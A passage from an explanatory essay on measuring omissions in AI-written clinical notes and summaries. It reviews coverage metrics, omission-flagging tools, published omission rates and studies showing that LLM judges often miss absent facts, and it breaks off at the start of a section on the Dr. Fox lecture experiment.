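| D, wrong allergy | 9 of 10 | 90% | 86% |

Note C's invented examination findings are not on the list, so they don't affect its score. Note D loses a point for the penicillin allergy, but it would lose the same point if it didn't mention allergies. Writing "No known allergies" is more dangerous than omitting allergies, because a doctor who finds nothing about them will probably ask.

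Note B scores zero only if partial matches get no credit. "Investigations arranged" partly matches the ECG, and "Safety advice given" partly matches the advice to call an ambulance. An evaluator who gave half a point for each would score note B at 10%.

The last column shows weighted coverage, which counts some facts more than others. It is the total weight of the facts in the note divided by the total weight of the list. Suppose the chest tightness, the penicillin allergy, the suspected angina and the plan each have a weight of 1, because a doctor who lacked any of them could make a serious mistake, and the other six facts have a weight of 0.5 each. The whole list then weighs 7, and note D, which is missing the allergy, scores 6/7, or 86%. Omitting the allergy lowers the score by 14 points, twice as much as omitting the two-week duration would. But 86% still looks like a good score, so an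 evaluator should report which fact is missing as well as the percentage.

### From the Pyramid method to medical fact lists

Coverage scoring is older than language models. Nenkova and Passonneau (2004), in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, proposed the Pyramid method, which starts from the idea that no single best summary exists. Several people summarize the same text, and annotators break their summaries into small units of content. A unit's weight is the number of summaries that contain it. As *A Survey on Neural Network-Based Summarization Methods* (2018) explains, the score of a new summary with k units is

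(sum of its units' weights) / (sum of the k largest weights available).

Suppose five doctors summarize the telephone call. All five mention the suspected angina, four mention the penicillin allergy, one mentions how long the symptoms have lasted, and no other fact appears in more than three summaries. A note with only the allergy and the duration has a weight of 4 + 1 = 5. The highest possible weight for two facts is 5 + 4 = 9, from the angina and the allergy, so the note scores 5/9, or 56%.

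A note that said only "Suspected angina" would score 5/5, or 100%, because this formula compares a summary with the best one of the same length. The score therefore measures how well the writer chose what to include, without checking that they included enough. To catch a nearly empty note, an evaluator has to divide by the weight of a full-length summary instead.

The method also took a lot of work, since people had to find the units and match them by hand. Automated versions existed, but according to *Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids for Manual Summary Evaluation* (2019), most researchers still used ROUGE, the word-matching score. With language models, both steps now take little human work.

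*DocLens* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to medical notes, with a single reference note written by a person. GPT-4 splits the reference into claims, and a model checks whether the AI-written note supports each one. *Claim recall* is the share of these claims that the AI note supports, and *claim precision* is the share of the AI note's claims that the reference supports.

*FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) uses a list of key facts, written by people or a language model, and measures completeness as the share of those facts that appear in the summary. On news articles, its completeness scores correlated with human scores at 0.69 when people wrote the lists and at 0.57 when GPT-4 did. The 0.57 is the fairer test, because the human scores were based on the same human-written lists used to get the 0.69. It is still well above the 0.31 for G-Eval, in which GPT-4 rates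 the summary without a list.

*MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) scores omissions without a reference summary. GPT-4 lists the facts in a conversation between patient and clinician and checks which are missing from a summary of the patient's history. It then lists up to ten possible diagnoses and rates how much each fact matters to them. The penalty for a missing fact is 1 point if it is critical, 0.5 if it is important and 0.1 otherwise. The penalty is also 1 point if the fact is the only evidence for or against a diagnosis, even an unlikely one. The summary's score is the sum of these penalties.

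In one example, a summary about a woman with fatigue left out her low hemoglobin (1 point), her slightly reduced heart function (0.5) and a trip to Vermont (0.1). The trip could become critical if the clinician suspected Lyme disease, an infection spread by ticks.

Three doctors reviewed 330 of these facts. They agreed with the program on 80% of its decisions about whether a fact was missing and on 89% of its importance ratings. These figures may be too high, because the doctors saw the program's answers to most of the questions and only had to change those they disagreed with.

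### Deciding which facts matter

All of these methods need someone or something to decide what belongs on the list. When a clinician decides by writing a reference summary, every gap in the reference becomes a gap in the test. If the reference for the telephone call left out the ibuprofen, an AI note could leave it out too and still get full recall, while a note that included it would lose precision. Using several references reduces the dependence on one person, but *Artemis* (2020) notes that the number of distinct facts keeps growing as more summaries are added, because the writers disagree about what is important. A hospital also has no references for today's patients, because it bought the software so that clinicians wouldn't have to write these summaries.

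A list drawn from the source would include the ibuprofen and everything else anyone said, so the weights have to separate the ibuprofen from the small talk. The right weights depend on what the reader will use the document for. MED-OMIT's weights suit a doctor working out a diagnosis. A penicillin allergy has almost no bearing on whether chest tightness is angina, so note D would probably lose 0.1 points for its error, the same as for the trip to Vermont. But the allergy is the most important fact in the note for a doctor about to prescribe an antibiotic.

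A third approach is to learn from past practice. Hospitals have years of records and the summaries clinicians wrote from them, so a model can learn which kinds of sentence clinicians tended to use. This requires no new reference summaries and no explicit theory of what is important, but it assumes that clinicians generally included the right things.

### Flagging omissions for a reviewer

A coverage percentage is of little use to a doctor who has to sign a draft, so *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses coverage to produce warnings. GPT-5-mini rates every sentence in the source for importance and for how well the summary covers it, and the program flags those rated high on importance and low on coverage.

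To set the cutoffs, the researchers first had a stronger model, GPT-5, label each document's omissions, using a human-written reference summary as a guide. They then chose cutoffs that would leave no more than 15% of a document's omissions unflagged on average, with 95% confidence.

On five collections of documents, the program flagged 89% to 92% of the labeled omissions. To do this, it flagged 29% of the source sentences in conversations between doctors and patients, and 62% to 72% in the three collections of long documents. One of those three consists of hospital records averaging 115 sentences. The program flagged an average of 71 of them, so checking the flagged sentences might save a reviewer little work compared with reading the whole record.

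Much of this comes from the labels. GPT-5 classed 48.6% of the sentences in those records as important and missing, or about 56 per record, while the summaries averaged about 17 sentences. One summary sentence can cover several source sentences, and hospital records repeat themselves, but a summary of that length could hardly have included everything GPT-5 classed as important, so an omission label that covers half of a record does not identify faults in the summary.

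In a small trial, the program's flags increased the share of omissions marked during review, but there is little evidence yet that they led to better summaries. Three clinicians reviewed 75 summaries, some with flags and some without. Without flags, they highlighted 50.4% of the labeled omissions. With flags, the clinician or the program marked 79.0%, and the reviews took no longer (about 11 minutes each). But the 79.0% includes flags that the clinician may have ignored. The clinicians' own highlights rose only to 60.3%, which was not a statistically significant increase, and an automated check found that editing reduced omissions by similar amounts with and without flags.

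### Learning from what clinicians used to include

Scoring every sentence of a long record with a language model also costs money each time. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) replaces that step with a small model trained on past summaries. The study used 5,000 internal medicine admissions at one academic medical center, with 2.9 million sentences of notes. For each admission, a clinician had written a "brief hospital course", the part of the discharge summary that describes the patient's stay.

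GPT-5-mini compared every sentence in the notes with that narrative and labeled 5.9% as directly stated there, 30.5% as indirectly related to something in it, and 63.5% as unrelated. The labeling cost $678. The researchers then trained a model to predict which sentences fell into either of the first two groups and tested it on 750 other admissions.

The table compares it with other ways of ranking the sentences. The AUROC score is the chance that a method ranks a random sentence the clinician used higher than a random one they did not use. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

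| Basis for the ranking | AUROC |
|---|---|
| How often the sentence recurs in the record | 0.506 |
| Position in the record | 0.537 |
| Length | 0.593 |
| Words used (best simple model) | 0.767 |
| GPT-5-mini's judgment of importance | 0.806 |
| OmitEHR | 0.828 |

The first row is relevant to the argument that copying keeps important facts visible. In these records, a repeated sentence was hardly more likely than any other to appear in the summary, so repetition was almost useless as a sign of importance.

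To check a new AI-written summary, OmitEHR picks the 100 sentences it ranks highest and uses a language model to flag any that the summary does not cover. This takes 18 to 20 seconds and costs $0.03 to $0.13 per summary, depending on the language model. Having the same model also judge the importance of every sentence costs 5.6 to 6.7 times as much. But with the cheaper model, the difference is only about 13 cents per summary, so accuracy is a better basis than cost for choosing between the methods.

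Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked flags from each method on 25 summaries, without knowing which method had produced each flag. At least one clinician confirmed 141 of OmitEHR's 250 flags (56%) as meaningful omissions, compared with 83 (33%) for the method that relied on GPT-5-mini to judge importance. Both clinicians confirmed 71 of OmitEHR's flags and 17 of the other method's. This result is the best evidence for OmitEHR, since reviewers with limited time will look at only the first few flags.

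OmitEHR's lead in the table is less convincing because GPT-5-mini supplied the labels for both training and testing. When two clinicians labeled 300 of the sentences, OmitEHR scored 0.820 and GPT-5-mini 0.857, a difference that could easily be chance. OmitEHR led when only directly stated sentences counted, but its lead on one of the two measures was not significant either.

Even the clinicians' labels record only what past summaries contained, not what they should have contained. Suppose doctors at this hospital seldom mentioned over-the-counter painkillers in their summaries. The model would learn to rank "takes ibuprofen daily" near the bottom, so the sentence would never reach the coverage check, and an AI summary could leave it out without triggering a warning.

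The review of 25 summaries could not reveal this kind of blind spot, because the clinicians judged only the sentences that a program had flagged. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they measured how many flags were right, not how many omissions the program missed. Counting the missed omissions would mean reading whole records, at about 580 sentences per admission. A hospital could do that for a few dozen patients before relying on the tool. Reviewers from elsewhere would be best, because they are less likely to share the habits of the doctors whose summaries trained the model.

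### What an omission rate is a share of

Published omission rates are easy to misread because their denominators differ. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports the study of 12,999 note sentences mentioned in the previous section. GPT-4 wrote 450 notes from transcripts of primary care consultations, and doctors checked both the notes and the transcripts.

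| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences affected | 191 | 1,712 |
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Rate | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Average per note | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Could change diagnosis or treatment | 84 | 286 |

There were nine times as many omissions as hallucinations, although the omission rate was only a little over twice the hallucination rate. The omission rate was low because the transcripts were almost four times as long as the notes, and much of what people say in a consultation does not belong in a note.

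Comparing severity can mislead in a similar way. The notes contained more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, because omissions were so much more common overall. Asgari and colleagues stress that an individual hallucination was more likely than an individual omission to be major (44% compared with 17%).

The study reports omissions as 3.45% of all transcript sentences but does not report how many sentences were relevant, so its coverage is unknown. An average transcript had 110 sentences and 3.8 omissions. If 30 of the sentences were relevant, the omissions would be 13% of them, and coverage would be 87% rather than 96.55%.

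These averages also combine 18 versions of the software's instructions and workflow, some much better than others. One change to the instructions reduced major omissions from 24 to 10 across 25 notes. The new version included an instruction to be precise and avoid generalizing terms, a sensible way to discourage notes like B.

Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, used a third denominator, the number of summaries. Emergency medicine residents checked GPT-4's summaries of 100 visits and found that 47% left out relevant information. The most common gap was an abnormal examination finding, such as a heart murmur. Most omissions had little potential for harm, but one summary left out a patient's eye pressure and another left out that staff had activated the hospital's emergency stroke response. A reviewer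 judged that either omission could lead to permanent harm.

Asgari and colleagues' notes had an average of 3.8 omissions each, so the share with at least one was probably well above 47%, the top of the range of reported omission rates that Bedi and colleagues describe (3–4% to 47%). The notes look far more complete in that comparison because the rates have different denominators. The two studies also used different sources and standards of relevance, so even a common denominator would not make them fully comparable.

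Both studies tested versions of GPT-4 from June 2023, so their rates are a poor guide to what a current model would leave out. The general pattern may still hold, though. Lin and colleagues cite a 2026 evaluation of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and only 5 hallucinations.

For record summarizers, the evaluator must also decide which notes count as the source. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes an evaluation of a summarizer from Epic, a large supplier of hospital record software. On average, the tool used only 5.8% of a patient's available notes. Some of the unused notes were surely repetitive or irrelevant, but a summary could have missed a diagnosis recorded in one of them and still scored 100% if the evaluator had listed facts only from the notes the tool used.

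### Padding, and what conciseness adds

Asgari and colleagues point out that every good summary leaves things out, but a coverage score doesn't penalize unnecessary detail. An AI scribe that pasted the full transcript into the record would score 100%, and so would note A with a page of small talk added. Tuning a product for coverage alone would probably produce long notes, which are already a common complaint about scribes.

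Song and colleagues therefore pair completeness with *conciseness*, the share of a summary's sentences that contain at least one key fact:

completeness = key facts found in the summary / all key facts

conciseness = sentences with a key fact / all sentences in the summary

In one example, a three-sentence summary contains three of the four key facts, so its completeness is 75%. Two of its three sentences contain a key fact, so its conciseness is 67%.

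All eight sentences of note A contain a fact from the list, so its conciseness is 100%. If a scribe added note B's six phrases to the end of note A, completeness would stay at 100%, but conciseness would fall to 8/14, or 57%. Using both scores therefore helps detect notes that omit facts as well as notes that contain too much filler.

Conciseness misses padding that shares a sentence with a key fact. A scribe could write "Takes ramipril and enjoyed a recent holiday in Spain" without lowering its score. Counting claims instead of sentences, as Xie and colleagues do, mostly solves this. But neither count detects repetition. If a note stated the penicillin allergy five times, all five sentences would contain a key fact, and conciseness would still be 100%.

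Both scores also depend on the same list. A useful fact missing from the list counts as padding, so a poor list can lower a note's score for being more informative than the evaluator expected.

*Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026) still uses both completeness and conciseness, and notes that they do not directly assess faithfulness. Note D has seven sentences, and only "No known allergies" contains no fact from the list, so the note's conciseness is 86%. If that sentence read "Safety advice given" instead, neither score would change. An evaluator also needs a faithfulness check to distinguish the dangerous statement about allergies from the useless one about safety advice.

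## Whether AI judges notice missing facts

A coverage score needs a list of facts, and making a good list takes work even with a language model's help. An evaluator can skip the list by using an AI judge, which means giving a model the source and the document and asking how good the document is or whether anything is missing. The model answers in seconds and often agrees with physicians. But a judge could match physicians' ratings and still fail to detect that a scribe left out a penicillin allergy.

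### A judge that fills in the PDSQI-9

In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) had language models fill in the PDSQI-9, the form for rating AI-written record summaries. They reused the summaries and physicians' scores from the form's validation. Each model received the patient's notes, the summary, the form, and the specialty of the doctor who would read it. OpenAI's o3-mini, given five scored examples, did best. On 40 test summaries, its scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with the physicians' scores (confidence interval 0.772 to 0.854). The model took 22 seconds per evaluation, at a cost of about five cents, while a physician needed about ten minutes.

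The coefficient measures the reliability of the average of two medians, one from seven physicians' scores and one from seven runs of the model. By the formula used earlier for the PDQI-9, the reliability of either median alone is about 0.69, which is typical. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports correlations between AI judges and experts from 13 studies, with a range of 0.40 to 0.94 and a median of 0.69. The coefficient also does not reflect differences in strictness, and o3-mini usually gave the same score as the physicians or one point more.

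The coefficient also seems to pool scores from different items. Its confidence interval is about as narrow as 300 pairs of scores would produce, and 40 summaries with eight five-point items each would supply 320. If the summaries are generally easy to understand but weak on synthesis, a judge could agree fairly well with the physicians by giving every summary a 5 for "comprehensible" and a 3 for "synthesized", without distinguishing one summary from another.

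Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, found that pooled figures can hide frequent disagreement with experts. They tested six models that hospitals can run on their own computers, using German clinical documents that experts had already rated. On summaries of medical reports, pooled agreement beyond chance reached 0.87, yet one of the best-aligned judges differed from the expert consensus on 57% of its ratings. It scored nearly all the report summaries too high for "succinct" and tended to score them too low for "thorough". When the judges chose the more complete of two discharge summaries, their agreement with the experts ranged from −0.06 to 0.39, while the experts' agreement with each other was 0.51. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends validating a judge separately for each criterion, which seems right given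 these results.

Even a good score on "thorough" would be indirect evidence, because a judge that took a point off every summary might look appropriately strict without finding any omissions. A direct test needs documents in which the evaluator knows exactly what is missing.

### Five hundred notes with one known flaw each

Fox and colleagues built such a test for *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (August 2026), the companion paper to their count of errors made by three commercial scribes. One of the judges they tested came from their own company, Composo.

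The easiest answer key to use would have been the clinician-written notes that public collections pair with recorded consultations. Researchers commonly score AI notes against these, but when the team had a model compare 98 of them with their transcripts, it found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The average was 10.7 per note in a British collection and 7.1 in an American one, and missing facts were the most common kind. Some notes turned a guess into a fact, as when "I think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis.

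The 100% figure is partly due to a strict AI auditor, and the British notes are brief by design. But even with half as many discrepancies, these notes would be a poor reference for checking omissions.

The team therefore worked from the transcripts. A model that had seen no note listed the facts each consultation established, and other model calls checked the list. To test this step, the team ran it on 27 consultations it had written itself, and the lists contained 646 of the 650 facts the writers had wanted a note to include. A model then repaired each clinician's note until it matched the list, which gave a sound note. The team made flawed copies of the sound note, each with one change. A flawed copy of note A, the complete telephone note, might differ only in omitting "Allergic to penicillin".

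Removing a fact from a clinical note was hard because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. When the team tried to delete every trace of a fact, 44% of the attempts failed, mostly because a trace remained or the note no longer read naturally. The team also made notes in which it deleted a fact's main statement but deliberately left a trace.

The finished set has 500 pairs. Five came from consultations that the team had used to develop prompts, so the main results cover the other 495, of which 293 have an omission and 202 have something added or altered. These pairs share 112 sound notes. Not all of the notes are fully sound, since 17 of the 98 repaired notes still failed the strictest check, so some of the false alarms below may be justified.

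### With the sound twin and without it

The first measure, *paired discrimination*, is how often a judge gives the flawed note a lower score than its sound twin, with a tie counted as half. A judge that guessed would get 0.5. One judge scored the flawed note lower in 27% of the omission pairs and gave both notes the same score in 63%, so its result was 0.27 + 0.63/2, or 0.585.

This measure overstates how well the judge would perform in a hospital, which must decide whether to trust a single note without a sound version to compare it with. The relevant figures for that decision are the detection rate on notes with an omission and the false-alarm rate on sound notes.

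Fox and colleagues tested eight basic judge designs with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The designs differed in whether the judge checked only faithfulness or also completeness, whether it answered yes or no or gave a score out of ten, and whether it judged each note once or eight times. The table shows four of the designs.

| What the judge checked | Form of answer | Paired, added or altered content | Paired, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Sound notes flagged |
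|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Yes or no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Faithfulness and completeness | Yes or no, eight times | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Faithfulness and completeness | Score, once | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Faithfulness and completeness | Score, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Across all eight designs, paired discrimination was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. The result in the first row is unsurprising because that judge was not asked about missing facts. The results in the other three rows are more worrying because the instructions told the judge to check for missing facts.

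None of the eight judges was usable on single notes. The second judge in the table caught 42% of the omissions, but it also flagged nearly a third of the sound notes. The scored designs flagged so few notes, with or without omissions, that their detection rates were statistically indistinguishable from their false-alarm rates, and changing the threshold did not help.

The same model was reasonably good at finding false statements in text from outside the team. On a collection of clinical texts in which physicians had marked the errors, the last design in the table found 51% of them with a false-alarm rate of 10%. That collection contains no omissions, so it cannot confirm the finding about missing facts.

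Changing the instructions helped only a little. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that a judge cannot catch a dropped follow-up instruction if its criteria never mention follow-up, however well calibrated it is. The instructions for Composo's production judge included a line stating that omissions were not errors. Deleting the line did not improve detection, but replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 16% to 26%, while the false-alarm rate stayed at 12%.

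The judges did somewhat better with a model from a second family, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two designs the team repeated with it scored 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions, still well below their scores of about 0.95 on added or altered content. One of them flagged 19% to 21% of the notes with an omission and only 1% to 4% of the sound ones, so ordinary judges can apparently find some omissions in a single note. How many they find depends on the model, and newer models may find more. The improvement may come from extra reasoning, because users cannot switch off Gemini's reasoning, while GPT-5.4 was run without it.

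### Why a gap is hard to find

The proposed explanation is that an omission leaves no text to check. A judge can check "Heart sounds normal" in note C against the call and find no support for it. If note A omits the allergy, no sentence in the note signals the gap, so the judge has to look for allergies in the call without a cue.

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava et al., 2025) found the same weakness in a much simpler task. The researchers gave 14 models poems, number sequences and changes to computer code, each with a copy that had about a tenth of its lines or numbers deleted, and asked what was missing. The best model had an average F1 score of 71%, although a simple program could do the task perfectly. F1 combines the share of missing items that the model listed with the share of its listed items that were really missing. When the researchers instead inserted lines from *Harry Potter*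 into the poems, the three models they tested found nearly all of them.

Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is *attention*, the mechanism a language model uses to draw on relevant words elsewhere in its input. A deleted line, unlike an inserted one, leaves nothing to attend to. To test this explanation, they marked each gap with the words "missing line". Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 67% to 83%, and the two other models improved by at least as many points.

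That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the marker also points to the missing text, which would help a person comparing two copies of a long poem too. The marker doesn't help with clinical notes, because an evaluator who knew where to put it would already have found the omission.

### Asking about one fact at a time

The remedy is to have models list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, instead of asking them whether anything is missing. Earlier coverage metrics work this way, and Fox and colleagues tested two versions of the method.

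The first version, a pipeline of separate model calls, works as follows:

1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript, about 39 per consultation, without seeing the note.
2. Another model removes weak entries and grades each remaining fact as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. A third model checks whether the note contains each fact.
4. The software flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

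The last step, the rule about critical facts, mattered a great deal. Flagging notes with low coverage works less well because one missing fact out of 38 lowers coverage by less than three percentage points. Sound notes averaged 95.3% coverage and notes with an omission averaged 92.9%, so a threshold can barely separate them. On a subset of the pairs, the team compared the two rules using the same verdicts on the same facts, at the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%. The coverage threshold caught 7.6% of the notes with an omission, and the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%.

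The second version is a single prompt written by an optimizer, a program that repeatedly rewrites a judge's instructions and keeps the versions that score better. The winning prompt instructed the judge to list the transcript's facts first and then check the note for each one. This prompt helped little until the team let the judge reason before answering. The judge then gave nearly every sound note a perfect 10, so any lower score could count as a flag.

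| | Separate steps | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Sound notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| What a flag contains | The missing fact and its importance | A score below 10 |
| Cost | $0.45 per note | $0.046 per run |

The single prompt's rates come from a majority vote over three runs, so reproducing them would cost about 14 cents per note. The team chose both flagging rules after seeing some of the results, which may make the rates slightly optimistic.

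The single prompt finds more omissions for less money, but a doctor may prefer the pipeline's flags, because "Check whether the note records the clindamycin allergy" takes seconds to act on, while a score of 9 out of 10 means rereading the transcript. The pipeline also needs a separate faithfulness check. Its paired discrimination on added or altered content was only 0.66, compared with 0.98 for the single prompt, because an invented examination does not remove any of the facts on the pipeline's list.

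Neither threshold worked well on real scribes' notes. The team ran both versions on 87 notes in which its earlier error count had verified an omission and 174 in which it had found nothing. The pipeline flagged 45 of the first group and 39 of the second. The single prompt flagged 74 of the first and 77, or 44%, of the second. Some of the apparent false alarms must be real omissions, since the earlier count used a very strict standard. But a hospital could hardly use a tool that flagged 44% of the notes that had passed a check. With a new threshold, the single prompt caught 32% of the notes with an omission at a false-alarm rate of 5%. A hospital would have to set the threshold on its own notes.

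For 34 of the 45 notes it flagged correctly, the pipeline also identified the same missing fact verified in the earlier count. However, the team matched the facts by shared words and calls the result only indicative.

### Facts that survive elsewhere in the note

Both versions fail when the dropped fact also appears elsewhere in the note. For example, a longer version of note A might say "Allergic to penicillin" under allergies and "Avoid amoxicillin, as the patient is allergic to penicillin" in the plan. If a scribe drops the first statement, a check for the allergy still finds the second and passes the note.

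The pipeline flagged none of the 57 omissions of this kind in the test set. The single prompt flagged four, or 7%, which is about its false-alarm rate. It flagged 53% of the notes from which a fact had disappeared completely.

One could argue that the judges are right to pass these notes, since the information is still there. Fox and colleagues respond that in 55 of the 61 such pairs they built, the surviving statement was under a different heading from the deleted one, so a reader who went straight to the usual place would miss it. That is a fair point about allergies, which doctors look up under a heading, but it is weaker for a symptom that is missing from the history and still appears in the assessment, which most readers will look at. These omissions probably do less harm on average than complete ones, and a tool that missed only these would still be very useful.

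The team suggests checking coverage section by section, which would treat the problem as misplaced text. That seems a better description of the problem, but nobody has tested the idea on these notes yet.

### How much comes from extra reasoning

The eight basic designs did not let the model reason. The team chose this setting to reflect what evaluators usually pay for, but it means listing facts may help only because it makes the model do more work.

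To find out, the team gave other judges a reasoning budget and tested them on 131 omissions that no optimizer had seen.

| Judge | Paired discrimination on omissions |
|---|---|
| Plain judge of faithfulness and completeness | 0.570 |
| The same, with a list of the transcript's facts | 0.634 |
| The same, with reasoning | 0.670 |
| The same, with the list and reasoning | 0.699 |
| Separate check for each fact, without reasoning | 0.786 |

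Reasoning closed nearly half the gap between the plain judge and the simplest version of the pipeline, which lists facts and checks them without grading their importance. The results for the eight designs therefore understate what a judge can do with a reasoning budget. But reasoning doesn't replace the separate checks, because even a judge with both the list of facts and the reasoning budget did worse when it had to express everything in one overall score. Reasoning also helped judges detect added or altered content, so omissions remained harder to detect.

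The gain from reasoning also depends on the prompt. A judge with eight worked examples of omissions gained almost nothing. The judge with the optimizer's prompt gained the most, rising from 0.546 to 0.669, but this only matched the plain judge's 0.670. Its practical advantage is that it gives sound notes a 10, which makes the threshold easy to set. The team did not test the plain judge with a reasoning budget, so the optimizer's instruction to list the facts may contribute less than the main result suggests.

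### Agreeing on which facts are critical

The pipeline flags a note only for critical facts, so it depends on models recognising them. Without written guidance, they do this badly. Two successive models from the same company graded the importance of 171 details that a scribe might get wrong. They agreed on 66%, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.18. The disagreement was lopsided, with one model calling critical 37 of the 52 details that the other called supporting.

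Fox and colleagues then wrote a rubric that grades a fact as critical if getting it wrong would plausibly lead the next clinician to act differently or create a safety risk. A fact is supporting if the error would only make the note a materially weaker record, and peripheral otherwise. Two models from different companies graded 683 details with this rubric, and their agreement rose to a kappa of 0.66. The models and details had also changed, so the rubric may not account for the whole increase. An independent clinician used the rubric on 12 errors from the earlier count, giving the same grade to nine and differing by one grade on the other three.

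Even with good agreement on a rubric, it can be unclear which missing facts should count as serious. A physician on the team regraded ten facts that had triggered the pipeline's flags and at first called only one critical. After reviewing them again with more context, the physician called six critical and considered all ten clinically material. If the pipeline also flagged notes for missing supporting facts, it would catch 59% of the notes with an omission but flag 36% of the sound ones. Good notes omit many supporting facts, and readers are usually better off without them.

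### Whether the test favours the remedy

The pipeline and the method that built the test both start by using the same model to list the facts in a transcript. The pipeline might therefore score best because its list resembles the answer key, even if it is no better at finding what a clinician would miss.

Fox and colleagues reply that a cruder fact-checking method, with its own prompts and a different model making the list, scored 0.80 on the same pairs, about the same as the pipeline. This largely answers the worry about the shared model, but not the deeper worry, because the cruder method also counts any listed fact missing from the note as an omission. They also cite the near-perfect recovery of the 650 facts, which shows that the lists are complete but not that every entry belongs in a note.

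The team also had a physician review ten notes on which the pipeline and the best of the eight basic judges disagreed. The physician did not know which answer came from which judge and sided with the pipeline every time. This is good evidence about those notes, but the physician was one of the paper's authors, and in six of the ten the pipeline had identified the fact the team deleted. The team acknowledges that no independent clinicians have confirmed that the omissions it studied are failures of documentation.

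Finally, they reply that another group found the same weakness in ordinary judges. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three models as judges of chatbots' answers to medical questions. In one of their two collections, clinicians had marked what each of 540 answers left out. The judges' AUC (the same measure as AUROC in the previous section) for separating complete answers from incomplete ones ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers.

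More detailed prompts mostly made the judges flag more answers as incomplete. In the second collection, adding worked examples and an instruction to search for missing information raised the share of incomplete answers that GPT-5 mini flagged from 39% to 57%, but lowered its AUC from 0.64 to 0.58.

When an AI judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on the reasons only about a quarter of the time. In one case, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on a pregnant patient's abdomen. The judge's stated reason was that the answer did not mention conditions such as preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Because both called the answer incomplete, an evaluator who compared only their verdicts would have counted this case as a success.

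DeLucia and colleagues' results support the finding that ordinary judges miss omissions, but they don't support checklists as the remedy. On the 540 answers, a judge that wrote a checklist for each question and then checked the answer against it did no better than chance, which seems to count against using one. In the second collection, the checklist judge's AUC was 0.85 to 0.93, but the researchers set that result aside because the same checklists had determined which answers counted as complete. Critics might suspect this circularity in the pipeline.

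The difference probably comes from whether the judge has a source for its list. A chatbot's answer has no transcript behind it, so the judge had to guess what a good answer would include, while a scribe's evaluator can take the list from what people said on the call. Listing facts should therefore work best with a full source and poorly without one. Checking a summary against a good list seems to be easier than making the list. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* reports that a panel of models reliably reproduced experts' judgments when it checked summaries for given facts.

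### Physicians and planted errors

People do not seem to have the same blind spot. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues, separate from their audit of scribes, in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught omissions about as often as false statements, roughly a quarter to a third of each. A physician reading a message about a new drug may ask what the patient needs to know, and can then notice a missing fact as easily as a false one.

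The physicians still performed poorly overall. Their detection rate on omissions was close to the two repaired judges' 25% to 37%, although messages are shorter than notes and the physicians reviewed them without the source document. In other published studies, human detection rates go as high as 92%, mostly on easier tasks. The fairest way to compare people with AI judges would be to have physicians review the same 500 pairs, but Fox and colleagues did not do this.

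## Deliberately empty text as a test of evaluators

An evaluator that fails to detect one deleted fact might still detect a document with no useful facts. The most direct test is to give it such a document. Researchers tested lecture audiences this way in the 1970s and essay-scoring software in the 2010s, and both gave the empty material high marks.

### The Dr. Fox lecture

Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly (1973) hired an actor to lecture on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education" and introduced him as Dr. Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behavior. According to *Forførende entusiasme* (Strømsø, 2016), a Norwegian review of the research that followed, the researchers took a popular science article on game theory and filled it with invented terms, false inferences and contradictions. The actor delivered the lecture with jokes and lively gestures for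 an hour, then took questions for half an hour.

Eleven people at a teacher training conference heard the lecture live. Another 11 mental health educators, and 33 educators and administrators on a graduate course, watched a film of it. According to a retrospective in Significance, a statistics magazine, everyone in the live audience said the lecture had stimulated their thinking, and 90% said it was well organized. Armstrong (1980) reports that none of the 55 people realized the lecture was nonsense.

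The study is famous, but it has two weaknesses as evidence. The forum thread *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture* lists the questions, which included whether the speaker seemed interested in the subject and used enough examples. None asked whether listeners had understood or learned anything, so someone who had followed none of the lecture could still truthfully rate Dr. Fox highly. All three audiences also got the same lecture, so the study couldn't compare their ratings with ratings of a sound lecture.

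Ware and Williams (1974), in *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"*, corrected both problems. The same actor recorded six lectures on the biochemistry of memory, covering 26, 14 or 4 teaching points in either an expressive or a flat style. Unrelated examples, short stories and previews of the lecture replaced the missing points. Each of 207 students watched one lecture, rated it on an 18-item form and took a 26-question test.

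| Delivery | Teaching points | Average rating | Average test score |
|---|---|---|---|
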